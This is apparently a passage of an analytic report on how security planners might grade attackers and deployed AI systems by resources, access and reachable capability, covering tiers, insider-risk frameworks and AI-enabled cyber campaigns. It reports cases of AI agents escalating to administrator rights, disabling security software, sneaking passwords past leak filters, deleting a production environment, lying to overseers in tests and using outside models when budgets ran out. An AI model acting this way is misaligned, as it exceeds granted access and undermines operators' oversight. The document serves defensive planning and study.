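| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots independently | Intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
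| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | About 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | 12 to 30 people, defined roles | 30 to 100 people, central command | 100 or more people, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that another party can withdraw | Purpose-built resources of its own | Large, sustained facilities | No fifth tier |
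| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang looked for capacities that would help someone use an AI system to cause harm and that recur in four earlier works: RAND's operational capacity definitions, a RAND study of AI agents in biology, an analysis of how to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's seven-stage description of a cyberattack. He followed a published method for building classification schemes, which lists conditions for when to stop, such as that no attribute repeats another and that the last round of revision adds nothing new. Zhang himself judged that his scheme met the conditions, and he reports no trial in which several people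 rated the same attacker and compared results.

He took the steps for four of the rows from existing theories. The organisational tiers follow a model of terrorist groups that its originator had applied to 254 cases. The infrastructure tiers draw on a method of intrusion analysis that separates what an attacker owns from what it uses but doesn't own. Tier 2 is therefore access, which another party can revoke, and tier 3 is control, which no other party can.

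Zhang based the boundaries for money and time on data. The cheapest case, the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament, cost the attacker about $75. The September 11 attacks, at roughly $900,000 in 2026 prices, fall near the top of tier 3. The sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, at about $69 million, is in tier 5. Among forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because few operations of that size have a known cost.

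The time tiers rest on less comparable evidence. For physical attacks, Zhang used planning times from 272 American terrorism cases. For cyberattacks, he used the time between a break-in and its discovery, which had a median of 14 days in the 2025 intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated. He acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation. He added a tier for attacks that take less than a day, partly because AI may shorten the whole process.

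From OC1 to OC5 on RAND's scale, the ceilings on money are in Zhang's tiers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the headcounts in tiers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5, and the durations in tiers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. None of the three drops from one level to the next. But Zhang's scheme allows 12,500 combinations, and a five-level scale can represent only five of them. RAND's scale would miss Zhang's example of a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or infrastructure but high domain knowledge and a long time horizon.

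### Three deployments of one model

Zhang wrote the six rows for people who misuse models. He doesn't propose using them to rate AI systems, and some rows fit that use better than others.

Suppose a company runs one model in three places, and experts have tested the model and rated its knowledge of hacking in the top tier. The chat assistant answers staff questions, has no tools, and ends every conversation within a day. The coding agent has a shell (a command line for running programs), one private code repository, permission to call other models, $5,000 of cloud credit and up to three days per task. The research agent works for eight months on the company's computing cluster, where it may retrain other models and start 200 copies of itself, but it can't spend money.

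| Attribute | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Research agent | Does the meaning carry over to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial capacity | 1 (nothing) | 2 ($5,000) | 1 (nothing) | Yes: a dollar buys the same server whoever spends it |
| Operational infrastructure | Below 1 (a text window) | 2 (one machine, one repository) | 2 by control, 4 by scale | Yes: machines and accounts do the same work for any user |
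| Time horizon | 1 (under a day) | 2 (three days) | 5 (eight months) | Yes, as calendar time, though not as hours of work |
| Technical sophistication | Below 1 | 3 | 4 | Partly: the row mixes skill with permission |
| Prior domain knowledge | 5 | 5 | 5 | No: the definition excludes whatever AI provides |
| Organisational capacity | 1 (one copy) | 1 (one copy) | 5 by number, unclear by structure | No: copies are not recruits |

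The research agent gets the highest rating for time and the lowest for money, and rating them separately preserves both facts. In a human attacker, that combination suggests a patient individual with no funds, but here it describes 200 copies of an expert system on a large cluster. The chat assistant's ratings are just as uneven, with the highest possible rating for knowledge and almost no resources for using that knowledge.

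The money rating used for human attackers applies to AI systems only if it counts what the system itself can spend. Eight months on a cluster may cost the company millions of dollars in chips and electricity, but the agent running on it can't use that computing time to pay a bribe or rent a server. The coding agent can spend its $5,000 of credit on servers outside the company, so it ranks higher for money even though it costs far less to run.

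The infrastructure row also needs two adjustments. The first is a zero, because Zhang's lowest tier already includes a consumer device and the public internet, which nearly every human attacker has and the chat assistant lacks. The second is to rate scale and control separately. Zhang's tiers add access, then control, then scale, so an attacker in tier 4, where he lists frontier-scale computing as an example, controls what it uses. The research agent has the scale without the control, because the company can close its account in minutes. Until the company does that, the agent can use the cluster as fully as if it owned it, so a single number would hide either how much computing the agent has or how easily it could lose it.

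Calendar time still matters for an AI system, because a long run gives it more chances to wait, retry and learn, and gives defenders more chances to notice it. A short run is less reassuring from an AI system than from a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy falls in the under-a-day tier, which Zhang labels "impulsive".

Headcount doesn't work as a measure of an AI system's resources. In a human group, each extra member has to be found, paid and trusted, and may bring a different talent. An extra copy of a model requires only computing time, which is already rated under infrastructure, so rating the copies separately counts the same resource twice. Copies also share the same knowledge and blind spots, so 200 copies don't have the varied expertise of 200 specialists. Human groups take time to develop the leadership and defined roles that Zhang uses to separate his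 tiers, but an operator can set these up among copies with written instructions.

Zhang defines prior knowledge as what an attacker knows independently of AI, because he wants to find out how much a model would add. An AI system has no such knowledge, so the definition can't be applied to it. An evaluator could enter the system's tested ability instead, as in the table, and this is worth recording. But that ability comes from the model, so it is the same in all three deployments and doesn't help the company decide which one to watch. Zhang's higher tiers also include practical know-how that people acquire through hands-on laboratory work, and a model that can describe a procedure may have no means of carrying it out.

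Technical sophistication falls in between. The research agent is rated 4 because it is allowed to retrain models, and the chat assistant would have the same skill if someone gave it the same tools. Zhang rates the most advanced way of using AI that is available to the attacker, which depends mostly on skill for a person and on what the operator allows for an AI system.

### Signs that human attackers no longer fit the ladder

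The argument for profiles also applies to human attackers. Analysts objected to rating people on a single scale of sophistication before AI agents existed. In 2017, Ben Buchanan made this objection in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, comparing two intrusions that had both been called sophisticated. Equation, a group that was probably part of the US National Security Agency, hid its code in the built-in software of hard drives, where it survived a complete wipe. The British telecoms company TalkTalk also called its attackers sophisticated, though at least one of the breaches reportedly used a technique that was many years old, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Buchanan argued that companies benefit from calling their attackers sophisticated because it excuses ordinary security and helps with insurance claims.

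Buchanan proposed replacing the single word with separate assessments. Six are technical and come from David Aitel, a former NSA operator: where the attackers get their tools, how they use them, how the tools communicate over the network, how thoroughly the attackers test, how well they keep their foothold, and how well they keep their operations secret. Buchanan added speed, mistakes and the scope of the mission. An operation can be strong on some of these and weak on others. The people behind Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, reportedly had an extensive test facility but put less effort into secrecy. Capable attackers also choose simple tools when those are enough, to save money and avoid exposing their best ones. Researchers believe Equation used its hard-drive technique only five times.

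Buchanan's components describe how well an operation runs, and most of them aren't resources like those in RAND's columns. He also thought that money and experience still decided who could attack well-defended targets, and that weaker groups would not catch up in attacking them. His paper therefore supports giving a single operation separate ratings, but it doesn't show that rich and poor attackers have become harder to tell apart.

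Anthropic has published most of the detailed evidence on that point. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. It also describes an extortionist who used a coding agent to steal data and work out how much ransom to demand, sometimes more than $500,000.

A larger case followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data taken. Anthropic estimates the AI carried out 80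 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that one or two people could do the work of the ten in RAND's OC3. That probably overstates the saving, because the figures leave out the labour of building the framework and may include many tasks a human team would never have bothered with. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Outsiders can't check the estimate against the logs, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical.

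The campaign also came from a group that Anthropic calls well-resourced, so it isn't evidence that a poor group could have done the same. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that Claude Code needed custom software around it to run such attacks, although most of the parts were open-source or commercially available. The memo adds that the attackers used the AI to exploit gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Still, the case does show that the number of people in an operation has become a worse guide to how much work gets done.

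Cases involving fewer resources came in September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose operators were undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, and saved notes let each session pick up where the last had stopped. One automated workflow found more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month. In Zhang's terms, a small group had gained defined roles and an institutional memory without recruiting anyone. However, the students were not beginners. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

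The same publication covers a lone French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, which let software use a model and charge the key's owner. The hacktivist found a previously undocumented flaw in the WordPress publishing software, exploited it on at least four websites, and in another breach took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Zhang's money row would be a poor guide to this attacker's computing power, because the owners of the keys were paying for it.

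Anthropic concludes from such cases that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tooling between state-backed operations and individuals, and that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. It also warns that it chose its most notable cases, which aren't typical. They show that resources that used to go together don't always do so now, but they don't show how often this happens.

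*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a much larger sample from the same company, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Technical sophistication correlated with the remaining parts of the score at only r = 0.28, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in them. The number of distinct attack techniques was about as weakly correlated, at r = 0.27. The operator of the November 2025 campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

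These correlations are weak, but nobody has comparable figures from before AI agents, so they can't show that the link between skill and danger has weakened. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The correlations show only that, among these users, skill predicted little about how much AI helped them or how much harm might follow.

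*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more cautious. It reports that mid-level attackers gain most, because they know enough to check a model's output and previously lacked the resources to work quickly. Weaker attackers miss the model's mistakes. Two families of ransomware, for example, contained the same encryption flaws from the same AI-generated templates. A single operator did break into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT, but directed every stage personally. If CSIS is right, the tiers are becoming less accurate mainly in the middle, where a small capable group can now work like a large one, while an attacker with no skill still can't do much. The commentary predates Anthropic's September cases, which involve more automation, though both small groups in them also had some expertise.

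### The reply from people who prefer tiers

Those who prefer tiers can accept most of this and still object that six numbers are hard to act on. A company that expects OC3 attackers can look up RAND's list of protections, but no one can write a separate list for each of 12,500 profiles. Zhang says the overall risk should depend on the combination of ratings, not on any single attribute, but he gives no rule for combining them.

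Two of his own examples show the difficulty. The first is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone and uses a shared university laboratory. The second is a group of five criminals who want money quickly and rent their infrastructure.

| Attribute | Graduate student | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 | 3 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Organisational capacity | 1 | 2 |
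| Operational infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Financial capacity | 1 | 3 |
| Time horizon | 4 | 2 |

One profile clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every row and higher on at least one. Neither the student nor the group meets that test, because the student is ahead on knowledge and time and the group is ahead on everything else. Adding up the tiers puts the group ahead by 15 to 13, but if knowledge and time count double, the student leads by 20 to 19. Tier numbers also aren't real quantities, since one step on the money row may be a few hundred dollars or several million. Anyone who wants a single order has to decide how much each row matters, and an overall tier at least lets people make that decision once, in public, with experts present.

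The ratings are also easy to get wrong. Zhang describes the student as having little experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits his tier 1, but he rates the student 2. He gives the criminals a 3 for infrastructure that they rent, though he defines tier 3 as resources an attacker owns. The two profiles would still be impossible to rank if both ratings were corrected, but if the scale's designer departs from his own definitions, busy security staff will probably do so more often.

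Guru and colleagues combine three parts into one score with four levels of risk. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add their parts instead, because they wanted the score to flag cases such as an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit with no harmful intent. This choice also affects the score of the chat assistant without tools. Multiplying gives it zero because it has nothing to act with, while adding counts its expert knowledge. Zero is a reasonable score for what the assistant could do alone, but not for how useful it could be to a criminal.

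Supporters of profiles can avoid a total by starting from the attack. For each method of attack, experts would write down the lowest rating it needs on each row of the profile, and a planner would check whether a given system meets them all. RAND's 38 attack vectors and Zhang's six attributes would need 228 such judgements, which is feasible given that RAND's five categories required 190 scores. But resources can replace one another, so a table of fixed minimums would wrongly rule out an attacker who lacks the money to buy an exploit but has the time to develop one. Common Criteria's points allow for such exchanges, though this means returning to a single total.

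Who will use the rating matters more than this arithmetic. The hospital is still better off with a tier because it can't observe an attacker's six ratings. But the company that runs the three deployments can act on most of the rows directly, for example by capping the coding agent's credit, restarting the research agent every month, or limiting the number of copies.

Even an accurate profile, though, shows how much a system has but not what its access leads to. Zhang's second tier for infrastructure includes a university laboratory, administrator privileges on a company's computers and an insider's position, because someone else can withdraw each of them. The coding agent and the research agent both get that rating for control. If the cluster also stores the company's model weights, the research agent's ordinary login is worth more to a thief than the coding agent's machine and all its cloud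 credit.

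## The case for grading an AI system as an insider

An employee who steals from his employer rarely needs much money, because he already has a pass, a login and some idea of where things are. Some writers on AI security think a deployed AI system is in much the same position, and that planners should compare it to a member of staff instead of an outside group. A planner who agreed would grade the research agent by what it can open and change inside the company, and much less by what it can buy.

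### Insiders in RAND's third tier

RAND's scale already fits insiders poorly. Its OC3 tier includes both well-funded syndicates and disgruntled employees, who may have no funds or helpers. RAND grouped them because defending against each takes a comparable investment, but the defenses only partly overlap, so its SL3 benchmark combines both sets.

In effect, access substitutes for money and staff. The employee's budget and manpower would put him in OC1, but his login raises him two tiers. RAND doesn't distinguish between levels of access, however. A receptionist with a building pass and an engineer who runs the servers holding the weights both count as insiders, though the engineer could do far more damage. The equivalence is also based on the cost of defence, so a planner can't use it to work out how many dollars or hackers a given login is worth.

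The grouping also fits poorly with RAND's rule that each category includes the capacities of every category below it. A disgruntled accountant in OC3 doesn't have the skills of a professional hacker in OC2. RAND handles this by scoring the best attacker in the category for each attack, so the OC3 attacker in the score table is a composite, with an employee's access in one row and a syndicate's skill in another. Later work can easily drop either the access or the skill. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* places at OC3 a ransomware gang that has its own attack infrastructure but no access to its victim before the attack.

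A capable AI agent with a company login resembles that composite more closely than most employees or gangs do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that agents inside an organisation have broad access, as staff do, but could act on the scale of outside attackers and overwhelm insider-security methods that rely on human labour. RAND tells defenders at SL3 to expect attackers with surprising access or abilities, because they work there, know of undisclosed software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. One agent could plausibly have all three advantages. It is unclear whether measures chosen separately for employees and syndicates would stop an attacker that combines the advantages of both.

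### What makes an AI system an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument for the insider view in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. The memo is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group. They reduce the US government's definitions of insider risk to two elements: someone has authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or people, and does something that harms national security. The definitions don't require malice, so an honest mistake counts.

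AI models already have insider access. The US Department of War has them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues' evidence of harmful actions comes mainly from tests in which models sabotaged work, tried to leak information, lied to their overseers or attempted to copy their own weights. They conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They also point out that most insider-risk rules apply only to "a person", so a government department could have a full insider-risk programme that covers its clerks but not an AI model with the same access.

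"Functionally indistinguishable" is too strong for this evidence. The memo cautions that misbehaviour in contrived tests doesn't show that models will behave the same way in use. The tests do support the claim that a model with a clerk's login could cause many of the same harms as the clerk, though nobody knows how often it would. That uncertainty matters less for a tier than for a forecast, because a tier describes an attacker's means.

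*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the comparison further and calls it "precise". It describes the most dangerous human insider as an employee who seems loyal but has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, and who passes audits and does good work until an unusual situation exposes the difference. The survey uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an AI system whose training has left it with the same kind of flaw, and concludes that no test before deployment can detect one. That conclusion follows from the definition, which covers only systems that behave well under test, and it leaves open whether such systems are common. A planner who takes the possibility seriously has a reason to limit a system's access, however well it did in testing.

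### A compromise without a break-in

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, describes what an insider of this kind would look like to an investigator. It examines whether outsiders could use public information to detect loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Over twelve weeks, a small team reviewed literature on open-source investigation, cyber threat intelligence, AI safety and technology governance, and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners. They had no confirmed case of loss of control to check their profiles against, and they describe the results as exploratory.

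They built their profiles on the Diamond Model, which analysts use to describe an intrusion by four features: the adversary, its capability, its infrastructure and its victim. They chose it because it starts from what an analyst can observe, it still works when some features are unknown, and practitioners already use it. An investigator may be able to see which servers a rogue AI system uses and what it has done to them, even though she can't interview it.

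One of the two profiles describes an agent that escapes and gathers resources. In the other, "institutional compromise", an agent stays inside an institution that has given it access to important systems for economic or political reasons, and it misuses or mishandles that access badly enough to cause significant harm.

Their example is a defence ministry that buys an AI system to run its military supply chain and gives it access to the inventory, transport, purchasing and budget databases. The ministry is in a hurry and tests the system only lightly. In pursuing its efficiency targets, the system starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of the threats and makes purchases that commanders didn't intend. When people question it, its explanations sound reasonable. Within six months the supply chain depends so heavily on the system that overruling it would disrupt operations.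 The ministry discovers the problem during fighting, when forward positions run short of supplies.

In this profile the adversary is the authorised system, which is trying to do well at its assigned task. Its capability comes from deep, legitimate access, wide freedom to decide, an ability to produce plausible explanations, and the difficulty of removing it once colleagues have arranged their work around it. The institution supplies the infrastructure, so the system doesn't need to steal any or escape. The harm falls first on the institution, then on its suppliers, partners and the public.

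Bollinger and colleagues list four places where intrusion analysis stops working here:

- There is no intrusion, because the institution invited the system in.
- There may be no clear incident, because the compromise builds up gradually.
- The victim and the operator are the same organisation, so it is awkward to call either one an adversary.
- Detection becomes a judgement about whether the system's behaviour still serves the institution, and no technical finding can settle that.

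RAND's tiers have the same problem, because they grade operations and the supply system never launches one. Many of RAND's 38 attack vectors are ways to get in or gain more access, which a system with enough access doesn't need. The money column doesn't help either, because the supply system may direct billions in purchases without having any money of its own, and the harm comes from the purchases.

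Bollinger and colleagues argue that institutional compromise requires only abilities that AI systems already have, and recommend giving it more weight than the escape scenario in near-term detection work. As evidence, they cite a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. Some systems had ignored instructions, and others had deceived users. People chose which conversations to post, and Bollinger and colleagues say that the transcripts aren't evidence of autonomous operations. The transcripts make the behaviors in the supply-chain scenario believable, but no institution in the sample lost control of its own work.

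Several strands of the research suggested that once an agent has proved useful, people check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. A system's real authority can therefore exceed its formal permissions. This is harder to measure than the previous finding but probably more important for a planner.

### Agents with ordinary office permissions

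The supply-chain story is invented, but in March 2026 Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* described three experiments with agents in the simulated office network of a fictional company, MegaCorp. Irregular is a security company that has worked with leading AI developers to test what their models can do in cyberattacks. The agents ran on unnamed, publicly available models, and their instructions didn't mention hacking or security.

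| Task | What the agents could do at the start | The request | What happened in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research in a company wiki | Log in as an ordinary user, run code, use the internet | A user wanted information from a restricted report | The agents gained administrator access and retrieved it |
| Fetching files for a backup server | Run commands with low privileges | An attacker inside the company's chat system asked for a malicious file | The agent obtained administrator rights, switched off the security software and downloaded the file |
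| Drafting social media posts | One agent could run code, the other could submit posts | A malicious user wanted a post containing login details | The agents found ways to get a password past the filter that blocks leaks |

Irregular gives no success rates or number of runs. Its online summary refers to offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but according to the full report the backup agent was very likely to refuse once the security software had blocked the file, and the two writing agents refused in most runs. Irregular doesn't give even a verbal estimate for the wiki task. These results show that the behaviour occurs, but a planner can't derive a probability from them.

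The attacks were also less spontaneous than the summary suggests. Two of the three began with a malicious person's request, although nobody told the agents how to get round the defences. The wiki agents received no such request, but Irregular had instructed the lead agent not to accept refusals and to make its assistant work creatively around obstacles. Irregular replies that developers commonly write such instructions because they help agents finish their tasks. If so, the experiment is relevant to offices that push their agents hard, but it doesn't show how an agent with less forceful instructions would behave.

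The agents' starting permissions are the useful part for grading. Each agent or pair of agents had the access of a junior employee and no budget of its own. RAND's money and headcount columns would put all of them in the lowest tier, yet in some runs they did what a company fears from a syndicate that has already broken in. Irregular argues that ordinary security tools failed because such agents do harm using permissions they already have. This is only partly true of its own experiments. The network boundary was irrelevant because the agents started inside it, but in the wiki and backup tasks they gave themselves rights that nobody had granted.

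### An outage with two explanations

Bollinger and colleagues regard a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as a small version of institutional compromise. By their account, engineers gave a coding agent a routine repair, and the agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it. The service was out for 13 hours.

The Financial Times reported the story, relying on Amazon employees. The Decoder quotes one senior employee from that article, who said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". According to the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, staff treated the company's AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. The engineers involved also skipped the usual approval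 by a second person.

Amazon disputes much of this. In a statement, it blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a spending tracker, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. Amazon told the Financial Times that its Kiro tool asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

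Neither account is beyond doubt, because Amazon has an obvious interest in blaming a setting instead of a product, and the newspaper's sources were unnamed. But in both, the agent could make a destructive change to a live system because of the permissions it was working under. Amazon's account is, if anything, the stronger support for grading by access, because it explains the incident entirely by the permissions and makes the AI's involvement irrelevant. The safeguards Amazon added included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which reduces what one engineer, or one agent working in her name, can do alone.

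### A scale by access

None of these writers proposes a scale of access, but their arguments suggest a simple one with five levels.

| Level | What the system can do | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Reply in text | An adviser on the telephone |
| Read | View documents, records or code | An auditor |
| Write | Create, change or delete material, run code, send messages | A clerk or junior engineer |
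| Administer | Change how systems work, including their security settings and logs | A system administrator |
| Grant access | Create accounts and give permissions to others | The head of the IT department |

The chat assistant from the earlier example has no tools. The coding agent can write to one repository. The research agent can write to the company's cluster, and it also has a small part of the top level's access because it can start 200 copies of itself under its own login. Irregular's agents all started with read or write access. If Amazon's agent deleted and rebuilt a live environment, it was working with administrator access, perhaps without its engineer realising.

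An operator can usually find these grades in the system's permission settings, without deciding how clever the model is or which human group it resembles. The levels also match decisions the company already makes. A manager who wants to lower a system's grade from administer to write knows which permissions to change.

The access levels rank insiders by danger only when the target is the same. Pistillo and colleagues list Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who had access to the identities of covert agents, and Terry Childs, a network engineer who had administrative control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network. Childs ranks higher on the access scale because he could administer his target while Montes could read hers, but few people would call him the more dangerous insider. Likewise, someone who can only read a model's weights may be able to copy them, so RAND wants authorised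 staff at SL3 to reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. A company would therefore have to give each system a separate grade for each thing it wants to protect, such as "read" for the weights and "administer" for the test servers. That brings back some of the work of a resource profile, but for only one kind of resource.

Agents can also combine their permissions. Neither of Irregular's writing agents could both run code and submit a post, but together they could. A company that graded them separately would miss this, so when agents talk to each other, it would have to grade them as one system.

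The scale works only for systems inside the organisation that does the grading. A criminal's AI system on rented servers has no access to a hospital's network when it starts an attack, so the hospital would put it at the lowest level, the same level as a harmless chat assistant. A system may also be an insider in one organisation and an outsider in another, as the AI companies' own agents were when they broke into outside organisations in 2026. The hospital still needs something like RAND's tiers for threats like these.

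### Where the comparison with staff fails

An employee, unlike an AI system, can't work in 200 places at once. His colleagues may notice if he acts strangely, and he leaves when the company dismisses him. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, addresses the more basic problem of telling AI agents apart. If 200 copies share one login, a security team may not be able to tell whether one or all of them misbehaved. Requiring a second approval also protects less when the reviewer is another copy of the same model, with the same blind spots. In Irregular's third task, the reviewing agent first refused to publish the password, but in some runs the writing agent persuaded it to.

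Employers also rely on knowing why people betray them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts human insiders, whose attacks depend on motivation and limited attention, with AI agents, whose insider risk comes from their autonomy. An agent earns no wage and has no debts, so checks on an employee's finances have no equivalent. A criminal can't bribe an agent in the usual sense either, but this may make matters worse, because bribing an employee takes money and contacts that a lone hacker usually lacks. The malicious user misled MegaCorp's writing agents just by claiming that management had approved the post.

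Fear of punishment, such as dismissal or prison, is the other missing restraint. *How to Count AIs* answers the objection that penalties work by causing fear and pain, which AI agents don't feel. It argues that agents behave in ways that tend to bring about particular results, and that saying an agent "wants" something need mean no more than this. On that view, a penalty could influence an agent by interfering with the result it was pursuing. This is a weaker restraint than prison, and a penalty may have little left to affect if the agent's deployment is about to end.

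Some of these differences help the defender. A company can more or less read an AI system's notes to itself, test a thousand copies of it before deploying it, and cancel every copy's access within minutes, none of which it can do with human employees or job applicants. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and defining in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access.

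Looking at the AI system alone can also miss part of the risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a worked example of AI risk at a company called RobotCorp with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The comparison showed that the example left out the possibility that an AI system might influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or open the company's systems to an outside attacker. In each case the danger comes from a person and an AI system together, and can't be seen from either one's login.

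Even where the comparison with staff holds, an employee's permissions normally change because someone in the company decides to change them. In Irregular's wiki and backup tasks, the agents became administrators halfway through a request, and nobody had approved it.

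## The case that a starting grade expires during a deployment

The main objection to grading a system by its starting position is that its resources may change substantially during a deployment. In Irregular's tests, agents that began with the access of junior employees made themselves administrators, so a grade that was correct at the start would have been wrong before they finished the request. The objection applies equally to an overall tier, a profile of six ratings or a level of access, if a planner assigns the grade once and then relies on it.

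### Where the changes come from

A system's position can change because the operator grants or withdraws something, because the system obtains or uses up something, or because its surroundings change while the system and its operator do nothing.

| Source of the change | How resources can rise | How they can fall | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Adds cloud credit, a tool or a newer model | Cuts the budget or cancels a login | The team that made the change, though perhaps not the security staff |
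| The system | Finds a password in a file, rents a server, persuades someone to share access | Spends its credit or locks itself out | Possibly nobody, until someone reads the logs |
| The surroundings | The company connects a second agent; a researcher publishes a flaw in software the system can reach | The software's maker fixes the flaw; an outside service closes | Several people, each with part of the picture |

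Operators' changes are the easiest to trace, but they can be large. The research agent in the earlier example runs for eight months, and few companies would keep it on the same model for that long. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months, a company that always moved the agent to the best available model would multiply its horizon by about 3.7 during the deployment, without changing its accounts or budget. Much smaller edits can matter too. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2024 Apollo Research preprint by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, points out that adding documentation for hacking software to a system's standing instructions could give it offensive skills that the underlying model lacks.

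Changes in a system's surroundings are harder to track because often nobody thinks of them as changes to the system. If MegaCorp had graded its two writing agents before letting them talk to each other, that change would have made both grades wrong without altering either agent's permissions. RAND also warns that its attack scores estimate current feasibility, which might change substantially for some attacks.

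Resources can also fall. A coding agent that spends $4,000 of its $5,000 on the first day can do less on the second, and a manager who keeps the original grade will watch it more closely than necessary. But the fall may be brief. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with an older model, found that the account for that model had run out of credit, and used a free model from elsewhere on the internet. He thinks limits on computing, which are common in tests and in real use, are the main reason models might have run unauthorised copies in mid-2026. If he is right, a tight budget lowers a system's starting grade but also gives it a reason to get more resources than that grade assumes.

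### What a system can reach

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses of what a system can do. Absolute capability is everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capability is what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capability adds whatever it could do after using its present abilities to obtain more affordances. In their example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator. Six-digit addition would be within its reachable capability but not its contextual capability.

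A starting grade measures contextual capability, but a security manager needs to know about reachable capability. The coding agent can change one repository and spend $5,000 in credit. It could use that credit to rent servers, and if an engineer has left a password in the repository, it could reach everything the password opens. Its permission settings list only the repository.

The chat assistant without tools has almost no contextual capability, but its reachable capability could still be large. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that can only exchange text with researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. The risk depends on how persuasive the model is and how easily the company's staff can grant access.

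The paper treats absolute capability and affordances as independent, which agrees with the earlier argument for rating them separately. However, Sharkey and colleagues expect the two to become correlated at high levels of capability, because thieves have more reason to steal a very capable system and the system is better able to copy itself elsewhere. An operator may therefore set a system's skill and resources independently at the start of a deployment and find that its skill has helped determine its resources by the end.

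Reachable capability is hard to use as a grade because it covers every affordance a system could *eventually* obtain, with no time limit. Given enough years, a capable system might reach almost anything, so the grade wouldn't help a company plan for next week. Tests can show that a system is able to do something, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't. A planner therefore needs to estimate how much the system could obtain before the next check.

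### The agent that accumulates

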